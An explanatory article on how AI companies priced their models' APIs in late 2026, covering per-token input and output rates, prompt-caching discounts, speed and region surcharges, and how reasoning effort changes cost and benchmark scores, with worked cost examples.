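# Price and performance of frontier and low-cost AI models: inference pricing, prompt caching and reasoning effort

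## What AI companies charge for

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply, such as an answer to a question or a working piece of software. Training a model takes a data center and running one takes costly chips, so most people who use one rent it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest sellers. Private users mostly pay a flat monthly subscription. Businesses and programmers mostly use an API (application programming interface), a connection over which one program sends text to the model and receives the reply. The seller charges for each API request by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Token billing has started to spread to subscription products too, and OpenAI now bills employees' use of ChatGPT by the token under some of its corporate agreements.

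In late 2026, these companies charged between ten cents and ten dollars for a general-purpose model to read a million tokens. Frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability on sale, are at the top of that range, and low-cost models sell for a small fraction of the top price. The cost of a finished piece of work depends as much on how many tokens the model uses as on the price of each token.

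### Tokens, input and output

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. In October 2025, Anthropic gave a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token. It also estimated that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a long research paper about 125,000.

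Sellers charge separately for input and output. Input is everything the model reads: the instructions, any accompanying documents, and the earlier turns of the conversation. A model keeps no memory between requests, so it has to read the whole conversation again each time, and the customer pays for that input each time. Output is everything the model writes, including reasoning tokens, which it generates while thinking and which the user may never see. Google bills reasoning tokens at the output price, which is the usual practice (Faisal, 2026, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*). Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they think. At OpenAI, this setting changes the number of tokens the model uses but not the price per token.

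The context window is the most text a model can handle at once, input and output together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for the reply. In *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis equates a million tokens with about 1,500 printed pages.

Output costs more than input because a model reads a prompt's tokens in parallel but writes its reply one token at a time. Parallel reading keeps the chips busy with arithmetic. When the model writes, each token depends on the ones before it, and the chips must fetch the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set in training) from memory again for every new token. Sellers share each fetch among many customers by generating their replies together, but a written token still takes more machine time than a read one.

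It is hard to tell from the price lists how much more output costs to produce than input. Every general-purpose model in the table below charges exactly five times as much for output as for input, though prices vary a hundredfold between models. The true cost ratio must vary with the size of the model, the chips and the length of the requests, so the fivefold price ratio seems to be at least partly a convention. Older models on OpenAI's corporate rate card of October 2026 have other ratios. GPT-5.3 costs $1.75 for input and $14 for output, a ratio of eight, and GPT-5.6 Terra costs $2 and $12, a ratio of six.

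A model's price also depends on who may sell it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and decides who offers the model. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card dated August 31, lists Claude Opus 5 at the same price, $5 for input and $25 for output, on Anthropic's own API and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have done with many of theirs, so any company with the hardware can host the model and sell access to it. Each host sets its own price, so there is no single list price, and a buyer with enough chips can run the model itself.

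### One price list, line by line

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, is a useful example because its price list includes nearly every type of charge that AI companies use. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens at standard speed. The other token prices are multiples of these.

Some prices apply to text the model has already read. They matter most for agents, models that work through many steps with tools and reread their own history at each one. The seller can store the processed form of a text (a cache write) and reuse it later (a cache read). A cache write costs $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes, 25% more than the ordinary input price of $8, or $20 for 12 hours. A cache read costs $0.40, a twentieth of the input price. Anthropic charges the same 25% premium for five minutes of storage and twice the input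 price for an hour. Its cache reads cost a fortieth of the input price on Claude Fable 5.2, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5, and a tenth on most older models.

Price also depends on how quickly the buyer needs a reply. Batch requests, which the seller processes when it has machines free, typically within a day, are half price. Since November, OpenAI has also offered 30% off for a reply within two hours and 40% off for one within eight. Fast mode costs double the standard price. "Ultrafast" costs three times the standard price until February 28, 2027, and six times from March 1. From then on, sending a million input tokens to the same model will cost $4 in a batch and $48 with ultrafast.

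Other sellers now charge similar multiples. Anthropic charges twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. An earlier Anthropic rate card listed fast mode at $30 and $150, six times that model's standard price. According to Faisal, Google charges $7.20 and $36 for priority service on its two flagship models, 1.8 times the standard price.

Long inputs can trigger a surcharge. They take up more memory on the chips, and the model has more earlier text to take into account for each new token. On GPT-6.2 Astra the threshold is 272,000 input tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Above it, OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices and raises the output price by half. The higher prices apply to every token in the request, so an input of exactly 272,000 tokens costs $2.18, and one more token raises that to $4.35. A 300,000-token input costs $4.80 in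 one piece and $2.40 in two halves, if the work can be split. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a guide for programmers, makes the same point about Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the threshold is 200,000 tokens.

The surcharge for long inputs may be disappearing. Puter's guide lists a single price for Gemini 4 Argon at any input length, and Anthropic's August rate card does the same for every model from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onward. A year earlier, Anthropic still charged double for inputs above 200,000 tokens on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

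Customers who need the processing to stay in a particular region, often for legal reasons, pay about 10% more. OpenAI adds this surcharge for models released since March 5, 2026, and Anthropic charges 1.1 times the standard price on all token categories when a customer requires processing in the United States. The surcharge is higher on Amazon's cloud for government customers, where Anthropic's rate card lists Claude Opus 5 at $6 and $30, 20% above the standard price.

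These multiples compound. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, Amazon's price table for OpenAI's previous frontier model, lists base prices of $10 for input and $50 for output. For a long request in a fixed region, these rise to $22 ($10 × 2 × 1.1) and $82.50 ($50 × 1.5 × 1.1). Discounts also compound. In August, a cache read inside a batch on Claude Fable 5.1 cost $0.125 per million tokens, one eightieth of the ordinary input price.

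AI companies charge separately for tools. OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches and bills the retrieved text as input. A machine on which the model can run code costs between $0.03 and $1.92 per 20-minute session, depending on its memory. Anthropic adds $0.08 per hour for agents that it hosts. Large customers can also negotiate prices. Anthropic has offered volume discounts case by case, so these customers may pay less than the list price.

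### List prices in December 2026

The table gives standard prices in US dollars per million tokens and the latest date for which its source supports each price. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reported the launch prices of Opus 5.5, which were unchanged on December 1. The prices of Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

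| Model | Input | Output | Cache read | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | Nov 21, 2026 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.40 | Nov 21, 2026 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 | Nov 21, 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | Dec 1, 2026 | Franzen; Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | Dec 1, 2026 | Faisal |
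| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | Nov 21, 2026 | OpenAI |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $0.10 | Aug 31, 2026 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 | $0.05 | Oct 31, 2026 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | Oct 31, 2026 | OpenAI |

Google also sells Gemini 4 Neon at $3 and $15, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at $1.50 and $7.50. A few specialized models cost more than any in the table. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, costs $20 and $100, and OpenAI sells it only to security customers it has approved.

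GPT-6 Astra, in the top row, was OpenAI's frontier model in September and now costs a quarter more than its successor. Old models often keep their old prices, so a company that never revisits its choice of model can end up paying more for a worse one. Temporary prices can also mislead buyers. Until November 30, Google charged $2 and $10 for Carbon and Argon, half the present price, so anyone who compared sellers in mid-November without reading the terms would have ranked them wrongly for December. Google had announced the increase by November 12, when EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026) reported it.

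### Why prices per token do not compare directly

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same price per token, but the same document can cost different amounts on each. Each company builds its own tokenizer, and different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Token counts also depend on the language and kind of content, so a ratio between the two models' counts measured on English prose may not hold for Japanese or code.

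Claude models from version 4.7 onward use a new tokenizer, which Anthropic estimates produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. Anthropic credits it with better performance on a wide range of tasks. On the August rate card, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A text that comes to a million tokens on Opus 4.6 comes to about 1.3 million on Opus 4.7, so it costs about $6.50 to read instead of $5.

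The same correction shrinks some price cuts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs $3 for input and its successor, Sonnet 5, costs $2, which is a third less per token. For the same text, the price falls from $3 to about $2.60, or 13%. Anthropic's 30% is an average and the exact figure depends on the text, so a customer with a large bill should test a sample of its own documents with both tokenizers before switching. The rule of thumb that a token is three quarters of a word also predates the change. On newer Claude models a token is nearer to 0.6 of a word, so a context window of a given size holds about a quarter less text.

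Models also differ in how much they write, and these gaps are larger. In Artificial Analysis's standard tests, Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning effort generated 260 million output tokens, against a median of 88 million for comparable models. Its list price was also twice the group's median, so its output cost roughly six times as much as a typical model's, although the price list shows only a twofold difference. The whole run cost $8,708, of which output accounted for about $5,200. Most customers would choose a lower effort setting for everyday work.

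Sellers now advertise on this basis themselves. The headline figure in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads, although its input and output prices fell by only 20%. Franzen attributes the difference to the model finishing tasks with fewer tokens. Some of it probably also comes from cache-read prices, which fell by 60% at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* likewise promotes the company's latest models as doing better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. However, the seller chooses what counts as a "typical workload", and a customer whose work differs may save more or less.

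### One request through the price list

Suppose a company asks GPT-6.2 Astra to find the unusual clauses in a contract. The contract runs to a little over 14,000 words, or 19,000 tokens, and the instructions add another 1,000. The model thinks for 4,000 tokens and then writes a reply of 1,000. The bill is the sum over all categories of tokens, each times its own price:

cost = (input × input price + cache writes × write price + cache reads × read price + output × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

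Without caching, the input costs 20,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.16 and the output costs 5,000 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.20, for a total of $0.36. The output cost includes $0.04 for the reply that the company reads and $0.16 for the thinking behind it, which is as much as the contract and instructions cost as input.

The same request costs a different amount under each of the options on the list:

| Option on GPT-6.2 Astra | Cost of the request |
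|---|---|
| Batch | $0.18 |
| Reply within eight hours | $0.22 |
| Reply within two hours | $0.25 |
| Standard | $0.36 |
| Standard, in a fixed region | $0.40 |
| Fast mode | $0.72 |
| Ultrafast, until February 28, 2027 | $1.08 |
| Ultrafast, from March 1, 2027 | $2.16 |

Switching models changes the bill more. With the same token counts, the request would cost $0.18 on Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Opus 5.5, $0.09 on GPT-6.2 Sol and less than half a cent on GPT-6 Luna. In practice the counts would differ slightly, for the reasons above, and a cheap model may also miss the clause that matters.

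The company may ask a second question about the same contract ten minutes later, again with 1,000 tokens of instructions and 5,000 of output. Storing the contract in the cache raises the cost of the first request from $0.36 to $0.40, because the contract's 19,000 tokens are charged at the write price of $10 per million. The second request reads those tokens from the cache for less than a cent and costs $0.22 in total, 93% of it for output. Together the two requests cost $0.61, compared with $0.72 without the cache.

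## Prompt caching and the discount for text already read

The contract in the last example cost 95% less to read the second time, because OpenAI had kept the results of the first reading. For a single follow-up question, that saves about ten cents. But an agent can reread its own history a hundred times in one job, and then the price of a cache read can affect the bill more than the advertised input price.

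### What the cache holds

Most large language models today are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The key acts as a label, and the value holds information that later tokens draw on. To process a new token, the model compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens and blends their values according to how well each key matches. The model needs the earlier keys and values for every token it writes, so it computes those for the prompt once, when it reads the prompt, and keeps them until it finishes the reply.

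Prompt caching keeps the numbers a model computes while reading a prompt after the request ends. OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that its cache stores these numbers, not the tokens themselves. When another request begins with the same text, the model loads the stored numbers and starts processing at the first new token. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the response is identical to the one the model would give without a cache.

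Sellers compare a new prompt with the cached one from the first token and reuse the stored numbers only up to the first difference. This matching beginning is called the prefix. Above the first layer, a token's keys and values depend on every token before it, so "bank" has different ones after "river" than after "savings". They don't depend on later tokens, so a customer can add to the end of a conversation and keep the whole cache. But changing one word on the first page changes the keys and values of every later token, even where the text is the same. For the same reason, a paragraph cached at the start of one prompt can't be reused in the middle of another.

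### Where the cache is and how long it lasts

OpenAI keeps cached text on individual machines, and a request can use it only if it reaches a machine that has it. Above about 15 requests per minute, some requests may go to other machines, which have to process the text again. Anthropic keeps the keys and values and a cryptographic fingerprint of the text only in memory, and deletes them soon after they expire. It never shares a cache between organizations, even when they send identical prompts.

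A cached text becomes available only when the first response starts. A company that sends 50 questions about one document at the same time pays the full price for the document 50 times. It would pay less if it sent one question, waited for the reply to begin, and then sent the other 49.

Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, and each read restarts the clock at no extra charge. The clock runs from the start of a request, so a reply that takes four minutes to write leaves the customer about one minute to send the next message. Rereading a 200,000-token conversation on Claude Fable 5.2 costs $0.04 while the cache lasts and $2.00 after it expires, because the model then has to process the text and store it again.

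### What breaks a cache

A request to a Claude model contains, in order, definitions of the tools the model may use, the customer's standing instructions and the conversation. A change in one part usually forces the model to recompute that part and everything after it, so changes near the start cost the most. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's caching guide with the company's rules for Claude Code, its coding agent.

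| Change between two requests | What the model must process again |
|---|---|
| New message at the end | Only the new message |
| Edited earlier message | The conversation from that message on |
| Summary in place of the history | The conversation, now much shorter |
| Web search or fast mode turned on or off | Instructions and conversation |
| Changed tool definition | Everything |
| Different model | Everything |

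Changing the reasoning effort also discards the cache on most older Claude models, though newer ones can keep it.

Switching models loses the entire cache because each model computes its own keys and values, which makes it less attractive to move a job to a cheaper model halfway through. Suppose an agent on Fable 5.2 has a history of 100,000 tokens, and each turn adds 2,000 tokens, 500 of which the model writes. Claude Opus 5.5 charges half as much for input and output but the same $0.20 per million tokens for cache reads, so switching saves about two cents per turn. Storing the history again on Opus costs $0.50, while reading it from the existing cache costs $0.02, so the switch takes about 24 turns to pay for itself.

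Some changes are accidental. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Silent and Costly*, searched nearly 149,000 merged code changes in ten popular open-source agent programs and found 120 that fixed a caching defect. In 108 of these cases, the program had shown no error and given correct answers, but it had cost more to run or reported its costs incorrectly.

The most common cause, with 37 cases, was a hard-coded list of models that support caching. When a seller renamed a model or released a new one, it wasn't on the list, so the program stopped caching. Another 41 defects came from prefixes that changed from one call to the next. PrivateGPT, a program for questioning private documents, put the current time, down to fractions of a second, at the start of its instructions, so no two requests began the same way and the cache never helped. The developer fixed this by giving the model only the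 date. In another program, a component that rebuilt the instructions on every turn raised costs by about 75%.

The study covers only defects that somebody noticed and fixed, so it does not show how many remain. To look for more, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that checks code for the same mistakes. It found 32 new defects in 571 other agent projects, including one in Anthropic's official toolkit for programmers. The usual symptom is a higher bill, so a customer's best protection is to watch the cached-token counts that sellers return with each response.

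### When caching pays for itself

A cache write costs more than ordinary input, so caching loses money on text that the customer never sends again. Let *w* be the write price and *r* the read price, both as multiples of the ordinary input price, and suppose the customer reuses the text *m* times after first sending it. Per token, caching costs *w* + *m* × *r*, and processing the text afresh each time costs 1 + *m*. Caching is therefore cheaper when

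*m* > (*w* − 1) ÷ (1 − *r*)

| Terms | Write | Read | Break-even number of reuses | Pays from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, most older Claude models | 1.25 | 0.1 | 0.28 | First reuse |
| One hour, most older Claude models | 2 | 0.1 | 1.11 | Second reuse |
| One hour, Claude Fable 5.2 | 2 | 0.025 | 1.03 | Second reuse |
| 12 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.5 | 0.05 | 1.58 | Second reuse |

On the terms in the top row, two requests cost 1.35 times the price of reading the text once, compared with 2 times without caching. Ten requests cost 2.15 times that price, compared with 10 times. OpenAI uses the same terms for 30-minute caches on several of its models. The break-even number can also be read as a probability: for a customer who may send one follow-up, paying for the five-minute cache saves money on average if the chance of a follow-up is above 28%.

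The much cheaper reads on newer models hardly change the break-even point, which depends mostly on the write price, but they matter when a customer reuses a text many times. They can also make refreshing a short cache cheaper than buying a long one. On Fable 5.2, writing a five-minute cache and refreshing it 12 times to make it last an hour costs 1.55 times the input price (1.25 + 12 × 0.025), while Anthropic charges twice the input price for a one-hour cache. At the older read price, the same refreshes would bring the total to 2.45 times the input price.

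Both companies also set a minimum length for cached text, 1,024 tokens at OpenAI for models since GPT-5.6 and 512 on the newest Claude models. OpenAI points out that, at its usual prices and with ten requests, a customer can save money by padding instructions longer than about 220 tokens to the 1,024 minimum.

### A hundred turns of an agent

An agent fixing a fault in a large program might start with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool definitions and code, then work for 100 turns. Each turn adds 2,000 tokens of model output and tool results to the history. The model writes 50,000 tokens in all.

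On the first turn the model reads 20,000 tokens, on the second 22,000, and on the last 218,000. For *n* turns, a start of *S* tokens and *a* tokens added per turn, the total is

*n* × *S* + *a* × *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

which comes to 2 million + 9.9 million = 11.9 million tokens, though the agent never has more than 220,000 different tokens in its history. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Over 200 turns the model would read 43.8 million tokens, almost four times as many for twice the work.

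With caching, the model processes each token in full only once. It writes 218,000 tokens to the cache over the whole job and reads the other 11.68 million from it. The table uses the prices of Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which both cost $10 for input, $50 for output and $12.50 for a five-minute cache write.

| | Ordinary input | Cache writes | Cache reads | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
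| No caching | $119.00 | – | – | $2.50 | $121.50 |
| Reads at $1.00 (Fable 5) | – | $2.73 | $11.68 | $2.50 | $16.91 |
| Reads at $0.25 (Fable 5.1) | – | $2.73 | $2.92 | $2.50 | $8.15 |

Caching saves 86% of the cost at the older read price of $1.00 per million tokens and 93% at the newer price of $0.25. The lower read price also makes a broken cache more costly relative to a working one. An agent that lost its cache on every turn would cost seven times as much as one with a working cache at the older price, and fifteen times as much at the newer price.

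Cheaper reads lower the cost of rereading, but that cost still grows with the square of the number of turns. Many agents therefore replace their history with a summary from time to time, which Anthropic calls compaction. If the agent in the example did this once, after turn 50, with a summary of 5,000 tokens, the job would cost about $12.60 with reads at $1.00 and $7.30 with reads at $0.25. The saving from compaction falls from a quarter to a tenth, so when reads are cheap there is less reason to discard details the agent may need later. The case for compaction is stronger on Claude Haiku 5.5, because every price rises fivefold once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens.

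### The cut in cache-read prices

Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, which introduced the feature in 2024, listed cache reads at a tenth of the input price and cache writes at a 25% premium. Anthropic kept cache reads at a tenth of the input price for about two years. On September 1, 2026, the company released Fable 5.1 and cut the price of cache reads from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that input and output prices stayed the same, and TechSpot reported that the price of cache writes did too.

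Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimated that the new model would cost 25% less than Fable 5 for typical workloads. TechSpot gives the company's estimate for heavily agentic work as up to 45% less. If the only price change is a 75% cut to cache reads, and the new model uses as many tokens as the old one, the total saving is 75% of cache reads' share of the old bill. A 25% saving would then mean that cache reads had been a third of a typical bill (25 ÷ 75), and a 45% saving would mean that they had been 60% of an agentic one (45 ÷ 75).

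Two programmers reported higher figures. In *Two Meters*, paddo (2026) priced ten days of personal work with Claude Code at list rates. Over 8,002 turns on Fable 5, cache reads made up 67% of the cost, close to the 69% in the 100-turn example. At that share, the cut saves about half of the total cost. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) put cache reads at 96% to 99% of spending on coding agents and concluded that the cut made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use.

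Woolf's range seems to be a share of tokens rather than cost. In the 100-turn example, cache reads are 98% of tokens but only 69% of the cost, because each output token costs fifty times as much as a cached one. Anthropic's estimates also fit this interpretation. Everything else on a Fable 5 bill cost at least ten times as much per token as a cache read, so if cache reads were 60% of the cost, they must have been at least 94% of the tokens. A saving of about half seems realistic for long coding sessions, but 70% seems too high.

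The cut applied only where Anthropic bills by the token. Subscribers instead have a usage allowance, which paddo says Fable 5.1 uses up faster than its predecessor did. Some users on Reddit reported exhausting a five-hour limit in 15 to 20 minutes.

More cuts followed within weeks, partly because the two companies were competing for the same programmers. On September 22, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with cache reads at a twentieth of the input price. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol the same day with cache reads at a tenth, and a week later it halved the cache-read price on GPT-6.1 Sol. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic lowered the input and output prices of its top models by 20% on November 9. Cache-read prices fell by the same proportion. The next table shows what the same 100-turn job would cost at each model's prices, assuming the same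 token counts.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Cache read, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | $1.00 | $16.91 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | $0.50 | $8.45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | $0.25 | $8.15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | $1.00 | $16.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | $0.20 | $4.43 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | $0.20 | $3.38 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | $0.10 | $2.21 |
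| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | $0.20 | $6.52 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | $0.40 | $8.85 |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same input and output prices, but the job costs 36% more on Astra because its cache reads cost twice as much. On September 1, Fable 5.1 matched its predecessor's headline price. By September 3, it cost less than half as much as OpenAI's new flagship for this kind of work, although the two had the same input and output prices.

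Further cuts to the price of cache reads would save less. On Fable 5.1, reads, writes and output each make up about a third of the cost of the job, so even free cache reads would save only 36%.

### What caching saves in practice

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting firm PwC, measured the savings from prompt caching in research agents. The researchers gave agents questions that needed repeated web searches, along with a 10,000-token set of instructions. They tested each of four models in 40 sessions without caching and 40 with each of three caching strategies.

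| Model | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78–79% |
| GPT-4o | 46–48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28–41% |

The ranges cover the three strategies. The savings for GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 are a little below the 86% in the 100-turn example, which has more rereading. GPT-4o is an older model with only a 50% discount on cached text, so its saving could not have been much higher. Google doesn't guarantee a saving from its automatic caching, which may explain the weaker result for Gemini. Lumer and colleagues filled the caches before each set of runs and recorded those writes separately, so a customer starting with empty caches would save slightly less.

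They also recommend caching only the fixed instructions, not the results of searches and other tools. In their tests, this cost about the same as caching everything, and the reply sometimes started sooner. On GPT-4o, the first word arrived 31% sooner with only the instructions cached, but 9% later with everything cached.

This advice does not suit long jobs. The instructions made up most of the repeated text in these tests, but in the 100-turn example the growing history accounts for 9.9 million of the 11.9 million tokens. Caching only the first 20,000 tokens would lower the cost from $121.50 to about $104, a saving of less than 15%. OpenAI's documentation also says that reusing the history can save more than caching the initial instructions alone.

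When caching works properly, the hit rate, or the share of input that comes from the cache, is 90% to 100% for coding agents, depending on the company that hosts the model, according to Woolf. The 100-turn example has a hit rate of 98%. A missed token on Fable 5.1 costs fifty times as much as a cached one, so even a small drop in the hit rate raises the cost considerably. If the rate in the example fell to 90%, the agent would write about 1.2 million tokens to the cache instead of 218,000, and the job would cost about $20 instead of $8.15.

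### Why sellers can discount reads so deeply

A cache read replaces a large calculation with a data transfer. The size of the difference depends on the model's design, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish for their models, but a rough estimate is possible for Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta. It has 80 layers, and its keys and values take up about 330 kilobytes per token, compared with four or five bytes for the text itself. The keys and values for a history of 100,000 tokens therefore take up 33 gigabytes.

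Computing those keys and values would take an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, about 70 seconds at 40% of its top speed. Loading them from the same machine's ordinary memory would take less than one second. Anthropic does not count tokens read from the cache toward the limit on how many tokens a customer may send, which also suggests that reads use little computing capacity.

After loading the data, the chip still has to go through the stored keys and values of the whole history for every token the model writes. Each customer has a different history, so sellers cannot share this work among customers as they do the fetching of parameters. In the Llama example, it takes about five seconds for a 500-token reply. Together with loading, that is about 8% of the time needed to process the history afresh. For most of the models above, sellers charge a similar share of the input price, 5% to 10%, for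 a cache read. The match is partly luck, since newer models differ in size and design, but it suggests that discounts of 90% or more can reflect real savings.

Storing a cache is cheap only if it is kept off the chip. The 33 gigabytes would fill two fifths of an H100's memory. Keeping them there for five minutes would be equivalent to using the whole chip for two minutes, longer than the 70 seconds needed to compute them again. A seller therefore has good reason to move idle caches to ordinary memory or disk, and to charge for storage whether or not the customer comes back. OpenAI stored text for free with its older models, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. In June 2026 the company announced that from GPT-5.6 onward it would charge 1.25 times the input price for cache writes, and in return guarantee that caches last at least 30 minutes (quoted in Willison, 2026).

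DeepSeek was early to adopt cheaper storage, and began keeping its customers' caches on disk in August 2024. It charged a tenth of the input price for cache reads and nothing for writes. Its models also compress their keys and values, which leaves less to store and load. By April 2026, according to Woolf, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million tokens for ordinary input and $0.0028 for cache reads. The cache price is a fiftieth of the input price, a larger discount than Anthropic or OpenAI offers on any model in the tables above.

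## How reasoning effort changes cost and quality

Once caching has made rereading cheap, much of the remaining bill is for text the model writes, including its thinking. Customers control how much the model thinks with the reasoning effort setting. Raising it usually improves the result, but each improvement tends to cost more than the last, and on some kinds of task the extra thinking barely helps.

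### What the setting controls

OpenAI offers five effort levels on GPT-6 Astra (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), and recent Claude models have the same five. A model's parameters stay the same at every level.

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it usually costs more per token. It can also store more facts, whereas more reasoning effort can't supply facts that a model never learned. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) describes a test of factual knowledge in which Claude Opus 5 trailed the larger Claude Fable 5, although the two were about equal overall.

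Customers can also cap the length of a reply, including thinking. At GPT-6 Astra's limit of 128,000 tokens, the output of one reply costs at most $6.40. A cap doesn't make the model plan a shorter answer, so if the model is still thinking when it reaches the cap, the customer pays for the thinking and gets no answer. This happens even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. Claude Haiku 5.5 at max effort hit the output limit on 2% of its attempts.

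Customers can also run several attempts at once and keep the best answer, and they can combine this with the other options. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a two-hour engineering exam with high effort, a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens and parallel attempts. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, the model beat everyone who had taken the exam. That result doesn't show how much the effort setting contributed.

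### How a model learns to think for longer or shorter

Developers teach models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the kinds of thinking that led to correct answers more likely. Longer thinking gives the model room to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, so its replies tend to grow during training. Left alone, they can grow on easy problems too. One remedy is to subtract a charge for length from the reward:

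reward = correctness − *λ* × tokens

Here *λ* is the penalty per token. The model gets the highest reward by thinking for as long as another token raises its chance of being right by more than *λ*. If the developer labels some training problems "low" and uses a large *λ*, and labels others "high" and uses a small one, the model learns to adjust how long it thinks to match the label. The customer's effort setting then supplies the label. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the details for their current models, so their methods may differ.

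At a given effort setting, the model still thinks less about easier problems. GPT-6 Astra at xhigh used an average of 382 thinking tokens on the simple questions in the study by Kelly and colleagues. It writes tens of thousands of tokens at its top setting on the much harder tasks that Artificial Analysis uses.

Effort labels also mean different things at different companies. Gemini 4 Neon at low effort averaged 787 thinking tokens on the simple questions, while GPT-6.2 Astra at xhigh averaged 204. Companies count these tokens differently, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

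### What thinking adds to a bill

In the contract example, GPT-6.2 Astra used 4,000 reasoning tokens, which were billed as output, and the request cost $0.36. If higher effort raised that to 20,000 reasoning tokens, the request would cost $1.00 for a reply of the same length. Sellers report the number of reasoning tokens but often show only a summary of the reasoning, so a customer can't easily judge whether the reasoning was worth the money.

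An agent at higher effort also takes more steps. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives results for AA-Briefcase, a set of office projects in which the model works through thousands of files to produce reports, presentations and spreadsheets. The scores are Elo ratings, based on head-to-head comparisons of models' work.

| Claude Opus 5 | Elo | Cost per task | Minutes | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
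| High | 1606 | $10.41 | 25.7 | 76 |
| Xhigh | 1693 | $14.26 | 34.3 | 91 |
| Max | 1720 | $17.79 | 36.2 | 103 |

Extra turns raise the input bill as well as the output bill because the model has to reread more. Opus 5 scored 27 points higher at max than at xhigh and cost 25% more. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means max would win about 54% of comparisons with xhigh. Scores were much lower at the lower settings, at 1470 for medium and 1223 for low. Max would win about 95% of comparisons with low.

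### Fable 5.1 and the discount that extra thinking used up

Artificial Analysis publishes the most detailed figures on reasoning effort. It runs each model through a set of tests called the Intelligence Index, often at every effort level. It calculates the cost per task by pricing all input, cache, reasoning and answer tokens at the seller's rates and taking a weighted average over the tests.

Fable 5.1 went on sale on September 1, 2026, with cheaper cache reads than Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that day that Fable 5.1 at max effort cost $3.76 per task, 20% more than Fable 5 at $3.14. It cost more because it used about 1.7 times as many output tokens, which outweighed the saving on cache reads. At the old cache price it would have cost about $5.16 per task, so the price cut saved 27%, close to the 25% that Anthropic had estimated for typical workloads.

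At max effort, Fable 5.1 cost more per task than Fable 5 but scored 66 rather than 62. At xhigh, Fable 5.1 scored 65 for $2.72 per task, which was three points more than Fable 5 at max and 13% cheaper. Moving from xhigh to max added one point and $1.04 per task. Across all five effort settings, the score ranged from 58 to 66, while output tokens rose elevenfold, from 13.1 million at low to 143.7 million at max.

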